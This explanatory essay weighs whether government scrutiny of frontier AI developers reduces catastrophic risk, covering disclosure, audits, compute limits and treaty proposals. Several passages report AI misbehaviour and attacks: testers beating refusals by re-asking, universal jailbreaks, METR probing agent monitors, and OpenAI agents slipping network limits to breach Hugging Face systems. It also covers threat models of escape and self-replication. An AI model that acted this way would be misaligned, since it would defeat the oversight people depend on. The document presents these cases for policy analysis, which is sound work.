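# Government Scrutiny of Frontier AI Developers: What It Can and Cannot Do to Reduce Catastrophic Risk

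## What regulatory attention is and whom it would watch

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and a handful of private companies build them. The skills that make these models useful for programming and science could also help someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's network, and a capable enough system might act against its makers' intentions. Governments have begun to watch the companies for these reasons. People who study this scrutiny disagree about whether it lowers the risk of catastrophe. Some think it does, some think it fails unless a government can also halt development, and some think it makes things worse.

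Regulatory attention means any sustained government scrutiny of a company's conduct, whether or not a statute requires it. It includes both a series of questions from a legislative committee and a law that forbids a company to train a model without a licence. A single critical speech or a newspaper investigation does not qualify, though either may lead to such scrutiny.

### The forms of attention, from weakest to strongest

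1. Inquiry and subpoena. Officials put questions to a company, which may decline to answer an informal request. A subpoena removes that choice, and the company must produce documents or testimony.
2. Disclosure duty. The company must publish certain facts about its models and safety practices, or file them with an agency, without waiting for anyone to ask.
3. Incident report. When something on a defined list goes wrong, the company must tell an authority within a deadline.
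4. Outside audit. The company must let people it does not employ check its safety practices against its claims, and give them enough access to do so.
5. Pre-release review. The company must hand a model to government or third-party testers before the public gets it. In strict versions it must also wait for the result.
6. Power to stop. The company must not train, use or release a model once an authority with the legal power to forbid it has done so.

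The ranking loosely follows how much a government can change what a company does next. A subpoena from an agency that can impose large fines may influence a company more than a duty to publish a document that nobody reads. Some attention carries no obligation. For example, the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk. It reportedly excluded open models when The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* appeared. Testers also don't always need a company's consent. The British and American testing institutes jointly assessed the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 was released on 16 July 2026 and was due to become downloadable by 27 July.

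An example from the same year shows why it matters who tests a model. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, published test results that put its V4 Pro model level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's testing centre, ran its own tests, some of them on questions that are not public, and committed to the set of tests before seeing the results. It found V4 Pro comparable to a model about eight months old. A disclosure duty would have given the government only DeepSeek's estimate, so independent testing was needed to find the larger gap. DeepSeek's figures made its model look more capable, but a company reporting on dangerous capabilities would be tempted to understate them.

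Actual laws mix these forms. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure and incident reports. An earlier draft would have added outside audits starting in 2030. Staff of the California Assembly explained that the AI auditing industry was too young to meet the demand sooner.

### The companies at the frontier

Computing power is the easiest way to see who is at the frontier, since training and running these models takes enormous amounts of it. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, gives estimates for five leading developers. It measures computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip.

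| Developer | Computing power in use, December 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million. The five developers' share of the world's supply depends on how long it takes for new chips to be switched on. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total in operation at roughly 16 million if the delay is three months and 12 million if it is six, which would give the five between 38% and 51%. Epoch AI guesses that their share is under half. The rest probably goes to recommendation systems, image and video generators, smaller developers, running downloadable models and similar uses. A few firms therefore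 dominate the frontier while probably using less than half of the chips, so a regulator could not find frontier developers just by looking for large data centres.

The cost of frontier development helps keep the number of frontier developers small. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, and OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

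OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it, mostly from another small group of companies. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A government that wanted to know who was training a large model could therefore ask the companies that own the hardware as well as the developers that rent it.

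Lawmakers need a more precise test than "leading". Under SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, and it has heavier duties. The legislators acknowledged in the act that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk too.

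That concern applies above all to open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a developer who publishes them lets anyone download, run and alter the model. On 1 September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) records, the four highest-scoring models on one general index were closed and the next four open. Estimates of the delay differ with the yardstick:

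- On general capability, the findings collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo on 3 December 2026.
- On hacking skills the gap looks wider. The UK's AI Security Institute measured four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In October, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, found a similar gap for a newer model.

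CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is at the long end, perhaps because private test questions are harder to prepare for. Three to eight months is a fair summary of the estimates. They compare only models that outsiders can use, so they exclude any model that a developer runs only in-house.

The delay matters because publishing a model's weights is irreversible. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI explains that the developer permanently loses these options once the weights are out, because people can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can see them. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused requests from AISI's testers, they got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Regulators who watch the leading companies therefore see a new capability first, and have a matter of months before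 a comparable model may be circulating beyond any company's control.

### What counts as a catastrophe

People use "catastrophic risk" for anything from a large industrial accident to human extinction. The statute SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. That work includes developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it, so a model can pose such a risk without being released to the public.

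The harm must also come from a single incident, in which the model does at least one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

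The statute then excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm involving the model and other software if the model did not contribute to it materially.

The threshold of 50 is lower than most people picture when they hear the word "catastrophe", and an earlier draft set it at 100. The conditions attached to the number narrow the definition more than the number itself does. A model that helps a novice make a pathogen that seriously injures 60 people meets the definition even if nobody dies, but a chatbot that contributes to 60 deaths over a year, one user at a time, does not. The treatment of hacking is stranger. On a plain reading, an attack that costs $2 billion falls outside the definition if a criminal directs the model step by step, because a human was supervising, but inside it if the model is left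 to run alone. The statute makes no such distinction for weapons. Governments have focused much of their recent testing on hacking, so the legal definition does not exactly match their practical concerns.

SB 53's threshold is best treated as a minimum. Most arguments over whether oversight can prevent catastrophe concern far larger events, such as an engineered pandemic or a system that nobody can shut down, and a method that works for an incident at the threshold may be useless against those.

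### The problem of timing

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the best-known statement of the general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's bad effects, people have to know about them and still be able to change course. Collingridge argued that these two conditions tend not to hold at the same time. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes him as saying that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and by the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

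The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why this happens. An early technology is still changing, and its effects show only once people have built it into products, spread it widely and worked it into the economy. Those same steps make it hard to dislodge, because they create customers, investors and habits that depend on it.

The dilemma does not prove that control is hopeless. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite it far more than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work, much of which concerns ways around it. Collingridge advised keeping several technical options open, preferring technologies whose errors people can correct, and limiting how entrenched any one technology becomes. A system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few very large units that depend on specialised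 and costly infrastructure.

Frontier AI does badly on that last test because it has only a handful of developers and depends on data centres. How easily its errors can be corrected depends partly on whether a model is open or closed. Nobody can recall an open model once it is released, but a company can withdraw or retrain a closed one far more easily than a city can dig up its pipes, at least until other businesses come to rely on the model.

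AI policy writers call their version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, took the phrase from an international assessment by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. If governments act early on thin evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for better evidence, society may be unprepared, and a sudden leap in capability could make it impossible to reduce the harm. This is a harsher claim than Collingridge's, which is that late control is costly and slow but still possible.

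Singer and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), describe the harm of haste a little differently. They argue that a premature response may entrench policies that do not work, since rules, like technologies, can become hard to change.

The international assessment, as Bommasani and colleagues summarised it in 2025, found established harm from scams, biased outputs and privacy violations, but growing and still unclear evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. These last three are roughly the dangers that SB 53 counts as catastrophic, and they have since become less hypothetical. Singer and colleagues report that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and have got into outside databases without authorisation. Neither is a catastrophe, but both are the kind of evidence sceptics could fairly ask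 for.

Both groups of authors recommend using regulation to produce the missing evidence. Under "trust but verify", companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the claims. The milder forms of attention are therefore useful even when they forbid nothing, because a government learns from disclosures and incident reports whether it needs to do more. Bommasani and colleagues add that evidence can exist before there are casualties, just as people can reliably predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report and helped write the Carnegie one, has since moved to Anthropic.

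The approach assumes that evidence will appear before the harm and that someone will be able to act on it in time. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a first step and list recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, among the problems California still has to address. If that process ran quickly, a report filed every few months could describe a model that its successors had already surpassed.

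## The case that scrutiny reduces catastrophic risk

Supporters of scrutiny claim that companies take more care when informed outsiders can examine their work, and that a government already watching the industry can step in sooner and more sensibly when it has to. They do not usually claim that a quarterly report will stop a dangerous model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was an early statement of the case for scrutiny. Its 24 authors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though authorship did not mean endorsing every claim.

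### An early blueprint

Anderljung and colleagues saw three features that set frontier models apart from other software:

- Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but a particular skill can improve suddenly, and nobody can test for every skill. Users also discover abilities after release. Telling a model to reason step by step, or connecting it to a search engine, can make it much more capable without changing the model itself.
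- Safeguards on a released model are unreliable. People keep finding prompts that get round them, and developers cannot guard against an ability they do not know about.
- Dangerous abilities spread. Running a finished model costs far less than training one, so many more people can misuse a frontier model than can build it. When Meta let selected researchers have the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted copies on public websites within a week.

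Rules on how hospitals or police forces use AI would miss much of the danger, because they would not apply to a criminal using a stolen model. The paper concluded that oversight has to start with the developer, while the model is still in training.

"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) proposed safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and ways to make developers comply. Under the standards, a developer would test each model for dangerous abilities and for how reliably it does what people intend, let outside experts test it too, and base its release decision on the results. A model with some severe risks and some safe uses might be released with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on users. If nobody could reduce the risks enough, the developer would hold the model back and consider deleting it. After release, lighter assessments would follow about every three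 months.

They suggested providing visibility through disclosure duties, audits and protection for whistleblowers. Their options for compliance were, from weakest to strongest, voluntary certification, an authority that could fine and publicly name offenders, and a government licence for releasing a frontier model and perhaps for developing one. They would have reserved licences for the riskiest activities and thought that requiring them for the models of 2023 could be excessive. This early case for scrutiny therefore already included a power to stop developers. Unlike a demand for an immediate halt, it proposed building standards and visibility at once and adding stronger powers if the evidence called for them.

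The paper acknowledged that hasty rules might prove hard to change or burden safety research. Regulators who know less than the companies risk regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer its regulator. The paper also warned that even expert regulation can strengthen the companies already in the lead.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Any such law needs a trigger, the condition that determines whom it covers. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish triggers based on the developer, the cost of a model, the model's properties and its impact, such as its number of commercial users. The choice of trigger determines what a regulator can examine. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the trigger should be the company.

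Their main objection to model triggers is that a model's size has become a poor guide to its abilities. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Shortly afterwards OpenAI released o1, a model that improved by using more computing power on each answer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below that threshold. Training computation is also hard to measure, because someone has to decide whether to count failed training runs or the computing power used to produce artificial training data.

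A law could instead apply when a model is found to have a dangerous ability, but then a developer could avoid the law by not looking for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive especially harmful while the public still depends on the companies for much of what it knows about the risks.

Some risks also lie outside the model. A spy might steal an important algorithm, an insider might sabotage the company's safety systems, or executives might quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent both. Rules on the *uses* of AI would also miss these dangers, and they would cover a great deal of harmless activity. Under one bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, a small business might have had to write a risk plan and an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

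The entity-based alternative would cover any developer that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and development. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A medicine's maker rarely does anything after selling it that makes it riskier, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight. American law regulates medicines mostly product by product, but it regulates many financial firms as whole institutions. A widely used AI system needs continuous monitoring and depends on its maker's security, staff and other models, so it resembles a bank's product more than a medicine.

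The practical benefit of regulating companies rather than models is clearest in disclosure. If each new model triggers a report, lawyers can argue about whether an update makes a model new. An entity-based law could require the company to report at regular intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in the systems it is training, storing or running, and to report between those intervals whenever it makes a major risky decision. That would cover internal deployment, which a release-based rule can miss. The proposal leaves open how strict the duties should be. The options range from simple transparency to the kind of constant inspection used at nuclear plants, with a chief risk officer who reports to the board somewhere in between. Under the proposal, the main task for now is to gather evidence.

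SB 53's trigger depends partly on computing power, but many of its duties concern the company's conduct. Ball and Ramakrishnan had described such a hybrid as a possible intermediate step.

A company might try to escape a spending trigger by splitting itself into smaller firms. Courts and regulators already treat such firms as one company in banking and labour law, and with so few frontier developers a split would be easy to spot. Weaker models that become dangerous in their own right are a harder problem, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) treats entity governance as a foundation that needs other measures on top, partly because entity governance works poorly for open-weight models and scattered development. Watching the largest companies would give a regulator a few months' warning,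 but no way to deal with the spread of open models.

### How scrutiny could make a company safer

The most direct benefit is that outside testers with access to a company's safeguards find faults, which the company then repairs. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) collect examples in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* David Rein of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also let British and American government testers try non-public versions of the filters that screen for dangerous requests. The testers found, among other weaknesses, "universal jailbreaks", which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their defences.

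These cases are good evidence that capable companies overlook serious flaws in their own safeguards. They are weaker evidence for making scrutiny compulsory, because the companies agreed to all of it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence when such assessments happen, what they cover and what becomes public. A legal duty would matter most for tests that a company does not want.

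Scrutiny may also change decisions before anyone finds a fault. Managers who expect an outsider to examine their decisions have a reason to decide differently, and companies that see a rival exposed have a reason to check themselves. The best measurement of this effect comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending press releases about serious violations to local newspapers. It used a cutoff to decide which cases to publicise, so chance largely determined which cases near the cutoff became news. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this to isolate the effect of publicity and found that other workplaces then broke fewer rules and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to match the improvement from one press release. Duke University puts the improvement in compliance at 73%.

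Employers seem to have worried about costly reactions from their workers. That might carry over to AI, since frontier developers depend on specialists who can find work elsewhere. But OSHA's inspectors had already found violations of settled rules, and workplace injuries are common enough to count. Catastrophic AI risk has few settled rules, and we can hope that catastrophes will be too rare to use for measuring improvement. Even in workplace safety, the American Economic Association cautions that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers may reduce the effect. Johnson's result makes it plausible that exposure can improve routine precautions across an industry, such as running promised tests, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a company would give up a valuable model.

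Scrutiny could strengthen the people inside a company whose job is to object. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early so that it can meet its release date. If the law requires a completed assessment that an auditor will read, a manager who wants to skip a test must overrule the safety team on the record, and the company's lawyers and directors have a reason to care about the outcome. The safety team has the same evidence, but it is harder to ignore. A chief risk officer with direct access to the board would strengthen the effect. This argument is based on incentives rather than measured effects, and it fails if the company learns to produce satisfactory paperwork without changing the decision.

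Many supporters want the same rule for every developer because of competition. If thorough testing delays a release by six weeks, a company that tests alone gives its rivals six weeks to win over its customers, a disadvantage that disappears if all of them must run the tests. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* cites Uber's 2018 self-driving crash as an example of the harm rivalry can do. Engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried that it would make the car look overcautious beside competitors' vehicles, and the car killed a pedestrian. Brundage and colleagues fear that voluntary audits would penalise careful developers, who would pay for them while less careful ones made similar claims more cheaply.

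*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a voluntary contract between a laboratory and its overseers binds only those who sign it, and that a laboratory facing a stop that could waste years of work can withdraw or move. Some frontier developers have proposed common rules themselves.

A common rule keeps careful companies from being at a disadvantage only against competitors it also covers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British AI regulation, warns that developers might leave the UK market if the UK imposed requirements they did not already meet. The European Union has a better chance of setting a standard that companies follow elsewhere, because its market is larger. Even in a large market, a common rule somewhat favors the biggest laboratories, because they can absorb its fixed costs most easily.

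Finally, officials who test models and read incident reports every month learn what is normal, so they can more easily recognise what isn't. They also learn whom to call and what they could order a company to do. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose, for instance, how long their internal models work without human direction and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Officials could use figures like these to see that AI research was becoming automated before the results reached the public.

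Without earlier scrutiny, governments would have to learn about the AI industry during an emergency. Brundage and colleagues observe that oversight of other industries often began only after major disasters. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, an essay on what would follow an AI disaster, takes the Three Mile Island nuclear accident as its model. The accident is not conclusively known to have killed anyone, yet according to the essay it led to rules that made new American reactors uneconomic. One commenter replied that Congress, reacting to an AI disaster, might accidentally outlaw some of the approaches most likely to make AI safe. Officials who already had several years' experience of the industry would have a better chance of responding well.

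### Would governments pay attention anyway?

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that many accounts of AI catastrophe wrongly assume an "inattentive humanity" that ignores the danger until it is too late. President Biden had just issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held an international summit, and Congress was holding hearings, although AI still had a tiny effect on the economy. Barnett took the timing as a sign that impressive new language models, more than any campaign, had prompted the response, and expected regulation to grow stricter as the systems grew more powerful. Barnett gave a 60–90% probability that before 2035 the United States would adopt rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models.

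If that is right, someone who can improve the rules adds much more than another campaigner for regulation in general. Barnett's cautionary example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which prohibited people from breaking digital locks even when the copying itself was legal. Some critics think it discouraged research on cryptography.

The most damaging reply to Barnett is that the same evidence supports the opposite conclusion. One commenter wrote that the policies of 2023 did not "just happen", because people worried about AI safety had put a huge effort into them. On this view, the summit and the executive order show that advocacy works, and attention might fade if the advocates stopped.

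Another commenter proposed testing this by looking at governments where such advocates had less influence. China regulated deepfakes and recommendation algorithms in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. Work on the European Union's AI Act also began before fears of extinction were widespread. But China's testing standard did not focus on catastrophic risk, while key parts of Biden's order seemed to reflect the advocates' concerns. The comparison suggests that governments will regulate AI without much prompting but may need prompting to address catastrophic risk. Government attention is also not permanent. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Barnett was right that badly designed rules deserve more worry than they get, but too quick to treat the government's interest as secure.

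*Warning shots* (2026) gives a newer reason to think governments might take AI risk seriously before a disaster. Politicians can often wait for a disaster before acting because their own lives are not at stake, but an AI catastrophe could kill them too. Governments took nuclear weapons seriously before they had seen one explode. A commenter doubted that abstract predictions persuade people like this, since most people change their minds only after something visceral happens.

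### Four conditions in a chain

Barnett's argument is mainly about whether officials notice the hazard. For scrutiny to lead to a useful intervention, they must also know enough about what happens inside the companies to locate the hazard, act before it causes harm, and aim at the right target. Any one of these conditions can fail even when the others are met. A government may be alarmed about AI but have no access to the model that poses the hazard. Even with excellent access, it may write a rule that covers large models but misses a small, capable one such as o1-mini.

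A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Give each of the four conditions a 0.7 chance of holding, and suppose for now that they are independent. The chance that all four hold is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24.

A government that is fairly good at everything would then succeed about one time in four. If its view inside the companies were worse, at 0.35, the total would drop to 0.12. Doubling that link to 0.7 would bring the total back to 0.24. Doubling any other link would have the same effect, but a link already at 0.7 can't double, and raising it to certainty would lift the total only from 0.12 to 0.17. Effort therefore helps most at the weakest link, provided that all the links are equally easy to improve.

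In practice, the four conditions are probably not independent. An agency with expert staff is likely to do well at noticing, seeing and aiming, which would raise the chance that all four conditions hold. Haste could lower it, since officials who act quickly may aim badly. If each condition has a 0.7 chance of holding, the chance that all four hold could be anywhere from zero, if their failures overlap as little as possible, to 0.7, if they always fail together. The calculation is useful for finding the weakest condition, but it should not be treated as a forecast.

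The chain also leaves out some of the benefit. A company that tests more carefully because it expects an audit lowers the risk before any official notices a particular hazard. But the calculation could also overstate the benefit, because it assumes that officials who act in time can make the company obey. A government laboratory may find a dangerous ability in an unreleased model and report it promptly and accurately, but have no authority to prevent the model's use.

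## The case that scrutiny fails without the power to stop development

People who hold the second position in this debate think scrutiny fails when companies are free to ignore warnings. Most of them also want testing and disclosure, but they expect companies to ignore the warnings that would cost the most to heed, so they want governments to be able to forbid the next step in development. Some add that governments may lose the practical ability to do so, perhaps without noticing.

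The power to stop development is a fifth condition for a useful intervention. Without it, officials have no chance of success with a company that ignores every warning, however well they meet the other four conditions. Companies do act on some warnings, but they have given reason to doubt that they would act when doing so is expensive. *Who Can Say No?* recounts that in September 2026 the leaders of the largest frontier developers said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone.

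### Why training is easier to stop than use

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain frontier AI if they later wanted to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff have drafted a treaty against superintelligence. He is not the Matthew Barnett who expected governments to regulate AI without much prompting.

Under Barnett's plan, states would forbid training runs above a fixed amount of computing power. To enforce the limit, they would gather every sizeable cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that makes large runs unnecessary, and inspect one another. People could keep using existing models.

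The plan targets training because training is hard to hide. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors to train, but the finished model can run on a few. To prevent training, inspectors can watch a limited number of large sites, but to prevent the use of a finished model, they would have to find and watch every small cluster that could run a copy.

Ordering the company to delete the model would not solve the problem. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies and saved intermediate versions on many chips. Even an honest developer could not prove to a rival country that every copy was gone. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

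This is awkward for pre-release review, which usually examines a model after most of its training. Barnett would count a model that can do AI research by itself as catastrophically dangerous even if it could not hurt anyone directly, because it could help build a model that could. By the time testers discover this ability in a finished model, the easier form of control is no longer available. Barnett wants very high assurance, however. A government that only wants to keep a model away from the public can forbid its release, which works as long as the company keeps the weights secure. Barnett accepts that the plan is less useful to governments that would settle for much less certainty.

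### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett lists fifteen developments, in four groups, that could make it impossible or much harder for governments to restrain AI.

| Group | What could happen | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware governance failures | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production, or someone defeats the monitoring | None |
| Erosion of the training limit | Developers spread training over many small sites, find more efficient methods or invent new kinds of AI; restrictions on research fail | Algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI and gains from running a model for longer |
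| Dangerous models | Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, releases it, or releases one that can survive and copy itself without human help | All three |
| Loss of political feasibility | Society comes to depend on AI, companies gain influence, states refuse inspection, deterrence is weak, or geopolitics changes | None |

Five of the fifteen developments are therefore almost impossible to reverse. All five involve knowledge or software, which people can copy at almost no cost. Chips are easier to control because a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones. Barnett rates six of the others as difficult to reverse and four as reversible.

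These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and some are debatable. For instance, Barnett calls the political influence of AI companies reversible, but warns that the companies may use their own AI systems to turn public opinion against restraint. One development can also cause another. A model that automates AI research would make that research much harder to restrict, because rules written for a small number of human experts would not cover the AI systems doing the same work.

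### What algorithmic progress does to a fixed limit

Algorithmic progress lets developers get the same capability from less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. The highest estimate comes from a colleague at MIRI. The width of the range is itself a problem for anyone writing a law.

Suppose a government forbids training runs above 10^26 operations, the figure SB 53 uses to identify frontier developers, at a time when a dangerous model would take 10^28. The limit then has a safety margin of 100. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, developers can train the dangerous model legally after

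log(100) / log(*r*) years.

That is 4.2 years if *r* is 3, but only 1.1 years if *r* is 60. Other margins give these results:

| Initial safety margin | Time until the limit fails, at 3× a year | At 60× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 0.6 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 1.7 years |

Making the limit ten times stricter would add about two years at the slow rate and less than seven months at the fast one. The government could instead keep lowering it, but to give the same protection after two years, the limit would have to be about 1.1 × 10^25 operations at the slow rate or 2.8 × 10^22 at the fast rate. Eventually, both permitted and dangerous runs would fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

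The calculation assumes a constant rate, which a ban might change. Researchers with less computing power for experiments might make slower progress, while AI systems that do research might speed it up. Barnett proposes restricting the research itself, and thinks some restriction would probably be necessary for any pause lasting more than a few months. One way to enforce it would be to track AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work. That is far more intrusive than inspecting data centres, a drawback that can be easy to miss in a simple proposal to cap computing power.

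### Putting a stop in a contract

*Who Can Say No?* focuses more on who holds authority than on chips. It welcomes promises by Anthropic and OpenAI to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but points out that no laboratory has said who outside the company could stop anything.

They would turn the evaluators into supervisors. A team inside each laboratory would draw its pay from a pooled fund, so that no company paid its own overseers directly. The team would take a concern first to a named senior manager, then to the board and finally to an independent body, with a deadline at each step. Someone who did not report to the chief executive would have the authority to halt three things:

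- the start of a training run above a stated amount of computing power;
- the release of a model above a stated level of capability;
- the use of autonomous agents outside a sealed test environment.

The laboratory would also publish how long each generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. It would commit in advance to the checks it must finish before the next step. In support of this measure, the paper cites an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in the company's internal training and tests got round network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. A supervisor with a legal right to stop the tests could have made the same mistake, so good scrutiny is still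 needed even with the power to stop.

A contract could create these powers without waiting for a legislature, but its limits on training and release would take effect only once an agreed number of laboratories had signed, because a laboratory that accepted them alone would fall behind its rivals. A signatory could later leave to avoid an expensive halt. Investors, insurers and cloud providers could discourage this by refusing to deal with unsupervised laboratories. The four authors think that this arrangement would hold only willing laboratories, and that lasting control needs a statute with licences, compulsory reporting and sanctions.

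They see the contract as a way to build expertise while lawmakers write the statute, and banking offers a precedent. Before statutory supervision began, New York's banks policed one another through their clearing house, which inspected members rumoured to be in trouble and could suspend or expel them.

Banking also shows that officials with the legal authority to stop a company may lack the nerve to use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns about it for years, but never used the strongest of those powers. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

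*Who Can Say No?* argues a moderate version of this position. For now it recommends only that companies publish who holds these powers and how they make their decisions, and it does not call for anyone to slow down. Three of its authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends.

### A worldwide law and a national ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, goes much further in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He starts from the premise that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In his view, methods that worked on weaker systems would fail in some unforeseen way, and humanity might not get a second attempt.

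If that is right, partial measures achieve very little. When one company closes, its researchers find other jobs and its competitors buy the chips it would have bought. Shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of the lives. A superintelligence built in the only country that allowed it would be as dangerous as one built anywhere else. Yudkowsky therefore wants a treaty that gathers the specialised chips into a limited number of data centres and permits their use only under international supervision.

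Yudkowsky argues that if a country defied the treaty's ban and diplomacy failed, the signatories should be willing to destroy its data centre with conventional weapons. Everyone should know the rule in advance and be able to avoid the force by obeying it. The same reasoning leads him to reject violence by individuals, which he thinks would not stop AI development and would discredit the cause.

Yudkowsky cites nuclear weapons as a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union slowed their spread without the world dictatorship that some people had thought necessary. The precedent is weaker than it looks because governments built those controls after the United States had destroyed two cities, and the first test-ban treaty followed the Cuban missile crisis. The governments that took the bomb seriously before 1945 tried to build one. AI chips also have far more everyday uses than weapons-grade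 uranium, so controlling them would disrupt more ordinary business.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the most ambitious American bill of this kind on 23 September 2026. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal department has rules and a review process in place. People who violated the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that after the pause, developers would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

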